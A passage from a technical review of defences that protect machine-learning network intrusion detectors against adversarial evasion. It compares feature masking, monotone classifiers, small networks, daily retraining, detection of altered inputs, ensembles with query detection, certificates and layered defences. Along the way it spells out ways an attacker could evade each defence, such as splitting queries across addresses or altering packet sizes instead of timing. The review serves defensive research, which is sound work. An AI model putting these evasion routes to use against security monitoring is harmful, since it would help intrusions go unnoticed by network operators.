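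Their result shows that the worst side effects of adversarial training are avoidable, at least for PDF files and narrow sets of changes. But the 0.56% false-alarm rate is still more than five times that of the best ordinary PDF classifiers, which was below 0.1%. A network detector with that rate would raise about 5,600 false alarms per million benign flows. The false-alarm rate can also change after a threshold is set. Zaro used earlier traffic to set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, but the rate was 1.4% to 1.6% on later traffic from the same recordings. A fair test of adversarial training would reset both detectors to the same false-alarm rate on recent traffic and then count the attacks each one misses.

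## Experiments with other defences

Adversarial training is only as good as the defender's guess about which changes attackers will make. Other defences alter the features, the model, the update schedule or the checks around the detector. The table shows which part of the gap between training loss and operators' goals each defence addresses.

| Defence | What the training loss leaves out | How the defence could help |
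|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-change features | Attackers react to the detector | Removes the features that are easiest to manipulate |
| Monotone classifiers | Attackers react to the detector | Makes some changes useless, whatever their size |
| Smaller networks | Attackers react to the detector | May leave fewer weaknesses to exploit |
| Frequent retraining | Future traffic differs from the recording | Keeps the recording current and makes an attacker's knowledge outdated |
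| Rejection and query detection | Attackers react to the detector | Looks for signs that someone is adapting to it |
| Ensembles | A miss can cost more than a false alarm, and attackers react | Raises an alert if any one model does |
| Certified robustness | A low loss does not guarantee the right label, and attackers react | Proves the label for a defined set of changes |
| Layers | Harm comes from incidents, not single flows | Gives defenders several chances to notice an intrusion |

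### Features that are hard to change

An attacker can slow down a password-guessing program but cannot choose how the server replies. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, rate each feature from 0 (hard to change) to 1 (easy to change). The score is the fifth root of the product of five factors:

- 0 if the feature identifies a protocol, address, port or service, since changing it would break the connection or the attack, and otherwise 1
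- a value from 0.5 for a feature with two possible values up to 1 for a feature with more than 255
- 0.5 + 0.5/2^c, where c is the number of correlated features
- 0 if the attacker has no access to the feature, 0.5 if access is only indirect and involves several other features, and otherwise 1
- 0.5 if changing the feature means altering the whole flow, as with an average, and otherwise 1

Features that score at least 0.87 count as highly changeable. They include 18 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15 and 31 of the 88 in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The defence either drops these features or masks them by replacing their values with a constant such as the training average.

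The factors are partly a matter of judgement. With two correlated features each, a duration would score 0.91, while an average gap between packets would score 0.79 and count as only moderately changeable. Yet a program that waits longer after every guess changes both the duration and the average gap.

Dropping features hardly affected performance on unaltered traffic. When elShehaby and Matrawy retrained a neural network on only the features with a score of 0, its F1 on UNSW-NB15 fell from 0.956 to 0.954. Masking features without retraining reduced performance more. Their figures imply that a random forest's false-alarm rate on UNSW-NB15 rose from about 1.2% to 1.8%, and on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 the forest began to miss almost 5% of attacks.

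They report that the defence substantially reduced evasion. Part of that result follows from the design, because an attack that changes only discarded features cannot affect the classification. A feature that is hard to change can also be a shortcut. For example, the selection always keeps the protocol, which is part of the shortcut that Flood and colleagues found in UNSW-NB15.

Dropping features can also make a detector miss some attacks. Zhang and colleagues removed three timing features that an attacker's changes might affect, and their detectors then missed most infiltration traffic. Restoring one of the three, the total time between packets returning from the other machine, raised the detection rate for infiltration above 97%.

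### Scores that can only rise

If an attacker can increase a feature but not reduce it, engineers can keep the feature and require that a higher value never lowers the score. A classifier with this property is monotone. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) explain the resulting guarantee in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. If none of the changes available to the attacker can lower any feature, a monotone classifier scores the altered attack at least as high as the original. So if the original raised an alert, the altered version does too, however large the change.

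In the linear detector f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.3, the attacker could lower the score by padding packets, which raises the second feature. A monotone version cannot give that feature a negative weight. If engineers set the weight to 0, the malicious flow (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) scores 1.9 however much padding the attacker adds. But the detector also stops treating a high second feature as evidence that a flow is benign, so the score of a benign flow at (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) rises from −0.1 to 0.7 and causes a false alarm.

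*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) also describes a less strict requirement, stability, which limits how far the score can move when an attacker replaces the value of an easily changed feature. If the second feature could move the score by at most 0.5, its weight could be −0.5, and padding alone could not hide a flow that scores above 0.5.

*More Is Never Less* (2026) reports that an earlier malware model built from monotone decision trees lost about 13% of its detection rate. In Chen and colleagues' tests on PDF files, monotone classifiers had stronger guarantees against inserted content, but classifiers trained against both insertions and deletions resisted unrestricted attacks better.

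Many flow features do not meet the condition. Gimenez and colleagues warn against histograms because an attacker can shrink one entry's share by adding other content. Similarly, adding small packets lowers the average packet size. Even a packet count can fall if the password-guessing program spreads its guesses over several connections, so a count of failed logins per account would be safer than a count per flow.

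*More Is Never Less* avoids dilution by scoring each text string in a program separately and keeping the highest score, so harmless strings cannot hide a suspicious one. A network detector could do the same with packets, but long benign connections would then be more likely to raise a false alarm. If each packet had an independent 0.1% chance of looking suspicious, 63% of benign connections with 1,000 packets would trigger an alert.

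Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one that works on suitably transformed features. The proof orders inputs by the robust detector's scores, so it doesn't give engineers a way to find the transformation. Their ERDALT system learns one from examples of attacks. For instance, if attackers can swap one system call for an equivalent one, ERDALT can learn to use the sum of the two calls' counts, which the swap doesn't change. Like adversarial training, ERDALT may fail against changes that its examples don't cover.

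### Smaller networks

In a May 2026 study, elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations to see whether a neural network could resist evasion without any added defence. They varied the number of hidden layers from one to five, the number of features, and the activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output. Attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks. Attacks succeeded least often against networks that used ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference.

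The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU activation. At a budget of 0.5, fewer than 30% of attacks on it succeeded. The success rate was over 50% against an adversarially trained ReLU network with four hidden layers, over 60% against one with five, and nearly 100% against deep networks with the other two activation functions, tanh and ELU.

This comparison does not show that a small network is a better defence than adversarial training, because the adversarially trained networks were deeper and used all the features, which the same study had found to increase vulnerability. A fairer test would compare the small network with and without adversarial training.

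The small network also raised more false alarms. Its precision and detection rate imply about 580 per million benign flows, compared with about 13 for a five-layer network with the same 30 features and no adversarial training. An operator who can tolerate at most 100 false alarms per million could not use the small network at that threshold.

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, and they count it as a strength, although the evasions still exist. Suppose that a detector's score is

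f(x) = 1 − 4 × max(0, x − 0.6)

and a malicious flow is at 0.5. The gradient there is exactly zero, so the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method leave the flow where it is. With a budget of 0.4, however, an attacker could move it to 0.9, where the score is −0.2. Projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random starting point would find this evasion 37.5% of the time, and ten random starts would find it 99% of the time.

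A gradient can also vanish because the network is very confident, as with defensive distillation. Several tests would help separate real robustness from either kind of masking:

- Attack the raw scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, which counters the effect of high confidence.
- Run PGD from many random starting points.
- Compute examples on a tanh network trained on the same data and try them on the ReLU network. If they succeed more often than the direct attack, the direct attack has missed evasions.
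- Use searches that need no gradients, such as Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacks or the one-feature-at-a-time search that Zaro used on decision trees.

DeepFool would help when the network is highly confident, but not with the example above, because it divides by the gradient. A network with one hidden layer may be small enough for an exact solver, which would determine whether an evasion exists within a given budget.

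Masking probably isn't the whole explanation. The attacks considerably lowered the small networks' confidence, so at least some gradients were usable. But the confidence figures are hard to interpret. elShehaby and Matrawy define the drop as the fall in the correct label's probability, so a network that switches confidently to the wrong label should show a large drop. Yet they report a small drop for deep networks that the attacks often fooled.

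### Daily retraining

Retraining lets a detector learn from recent traffic and may also make an attacker's knowledge of it outdated. elShehaby and Matrawy tested the second effect in a separate study on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They computed gradients for three detectors on one day, retrained the detectors daily on a mixture of old and new traffic, and used the original gradients to attack the updated versions. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples. The table gives detection rates under PGD.

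| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

All three detectors were above 90% accuracy after each update, but the plain neural network still missed 10% to 14% of the altered attacks.

The experiment covered only three days, and the dataset may exaggerate the benefit. Each kind of attack in the dataset ran within a short period, so a new day's data could change the detector more than a day's data from a company network would. The support vector machine's results also need checking. Its scores after retraining matched its no-attack scores to three decimal places for all three attack methods on both days. That would require the new weights to be almost unrelated to the old ones, even though the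 training data overlapped.

The study did not test an attacker who obtains the updated model each day and computes new gradients, or attacks designed to transfer between models. An attacker could use yesterday's detector as a substitute for today's and look for changes that fool several versions at once. When Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between three network designs, 22% to 90% of the examples that fooled one design also fooled another, depending on the pair and on whether the detectors identified the type of attack.

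elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, such as random padding, because these do not depend on gradients. They also cite evidence that an update can make a previously safe input vulnerable. Daily retraining needs fresh labels, too. If an operator took them from the detector's own verdicts, attacks that evaded it would enter the next training set as benign traffic.

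### Detecting altered inputs

A second detector can look for signs that someone has altered the traffic. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026) tests two such detectors against an attack called PANDA. PANDA turns 235 packets into an image with one row per packet, applies the fast gradient sign method to the 32 columns that encode the gaps between packets, and converts the image back into packets.

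The first detector uses the autoencoder's rebuilding error. It computes

error in the 32 timing columns / error in all 235 columns

and flags the traffic if the result is at least 0.16. For traffic to and from internet-connected cameras, the average was 0.037 before the attack and 0.32 after it. The second detector is a small autoencoder that examines only the timing values. The first caught 99.7% of altered windows of traffic and the second 98.6%, with three false alarms between them.

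The first detector did worse than those averages on two kinds of attack on a smart light bulb, catching only 28% and 24% of altered windows. The three false alarms may also be weak evidence of how often ordinary traffic would trigger one, because there were equal numbers of altered and unaltered windows, which suggests that most of the unaltered ones were the original attacks.

A more basic problem is that PANDA's changes largely disappeared when the researchers saved the traffic as packets, because saving rounds times to whole microseconds and keeps packets in order. The main detector's error then returned almost to its original value. The first detector was therefore tested on images that could not be reproduced as working network traffic. The second was tested on saved packets, but the main detector might have flagged many of those anyway.

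In both tests, the attacker did not know about the extra detectors, so neither was an adaptive evaluation. An attacker who knew that the detectors monitored timing could alter packet sizes instead. Operators can run an extra detector alongside the main one or only on traffic that the main one passes, but either way its false alarms add to the total.

Matrawy (2025), in *Using Machine Learning in Network Security*, describes a system that rejects inputs it identifies as adversarial and adds them to the next round of training. This means engineers don't have to invent adversarial examples, but the results he presents are for spam filtering.

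### Voting and query detection

Zhang and colleagues combined their three neural networks into an ensemble that passes a flow only if all three classify it as benign. Pointwise, their most efficient attack, succeeded 35.7% of the time against the simplest network and 13.9% of the time against the ensemble. Almost all the remaining successes came from infiltration and one kind of flood, while the success rate for botnet traffic fell below 1%.

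The rule reduces missed attacks at the expense of false alarms. The ensemble's precision and detection rate imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. Adversarial training raised that to about 1.1% and lowered Pointwise's success by only half a percentage point. Across all models and attacks, adversarial training lowered success rates by an average of 5.8 points for two-label detectors. (The paper's text gives this as the remaining success rate, but its charts show that it is the reduction.)

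Their third defence is designed to detect the repeated attempts that black-box attacks need. It stores the last 500 flows from each address and uses a small neural network to reduce each flow to three numbers, so that similar flows are close together. If a new flow is very close on average to its 200 nearest neighbours, the system can block the address. The defence detected four of the five attacks at the 201st query and the fifth within 208 queries, whereas Pointwise needs about 360 attempts per success.

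With all three defences in place, one attack never succeeded and the other four succeeded about 6% of the time. Most of those successes needed only one query, so the detectors had already misclassified the unaltered flow. Query detection therefore stopped nearly all evasion that depended on repeated attempts.

An attacker could evade this defence by splitting the queries between two addresses, or by sending three unrelated flows for every query, so that only about 125 of the last 500 flows are similar. Zhang and colleagues report no false alarms, but they simulated benign traffic by drawing flows from the whole training set, and a real backup server or monitoring program may send hundreds of nearly identical flows. The defence also does nothing against a transferred attack, which needs no queries. Real detectors seldom give an attacker the feedback that would make querying worthwhile.

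### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no change within a defined set can alter a detector's label. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better search might succeed. A certificate also concerns the label itself, so the mismatch between loss and errors does not affect it.

Randomised smoothing, a common method, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the model's outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies raises an alert, no change to the input with an L2 length below σ × z(p) can remove the alert, where z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, the limit is 0.23.

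For the password-guessing flow, which lasts 4 seconds on a scale that runs to 40, this proves that slowing the program to 13 seconds will not help the attacker if nothing else changes, but the proof does not extend to 20 seconds. Gimenez and colleagues make the same objection for malware, where an attacker cares whether the program still works, not how much of it has changed. They also report that smoothing significantly lowered accuracy on Windows malware. *More Is Never Less* notes that smoothing a file's raw bytes covers only edits of limited size.

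A distance limit around a flow also covers changes that an attacker could not make, such as changes to the server's replies and combinations of features that no packets could produce. Guarding against them may reduce accuracy for no benefit. A better certificate for a network detector would cover a list of actions, such as delaying any packet by up to a minute or adding up to 1,000 packets, along with their side effects on other features.

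Most certificates also apply to only one input at a time. An operator can prove that recorded attacks have no evading version, as Zaro did for the tree models, but each new attack needs its own proof. Monotonicity and stability are properties of the whole classifier, so they hold for every future flow. Even then, the guarantee covers only attacks that the detector would have caught unaltered.

### Host logs, signatures and analysts

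An operator can also add other checks so that evading one model is not enough. When the password-guessing program slows down, its flows look different, but the server still records every failed login. A rule that counts failures per account over a day would catch slow guessing that the flow detector misses. Signatures can detect known tools, and an analyst can connect a weak network alert with an unusual login on the same machine.

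Other layers of defence can also rule out changes that seem to help an attacker in feature space. In one of Matrawy's examples, an attack algorithm changed a flow's port from 443, which secure websites use, to 442. A firewall would probably block that connection whether or not the detector flagged it.

Adding a layer of detection helps less when the layers miss the same intrusions. If a flow detector and a login rule each miss 30% of intrusions, 9% get past both when their failures are unrelated, and 30% when their failures always coincide. Models that use the same features tend to share weaknesses, as the transfer of attacks between Zhang and colleagues' networks shows. A host log records different evidence, so a detector that uses it should miss fewer of the same intrusions as a flow detector, but none of the experiments described here measured this. An attacker who controls the machine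 may also delete its logs, and that evidence is lost unless the operator stores copies elsewhere.

Adding layers can also add false alarms if each layer sends its own alerts to the analysts. Uetz and colleagues' way of ranking alerts would help, because analysts could still see an alert for a slowed-down attack that leaves only weak signs in each layer.
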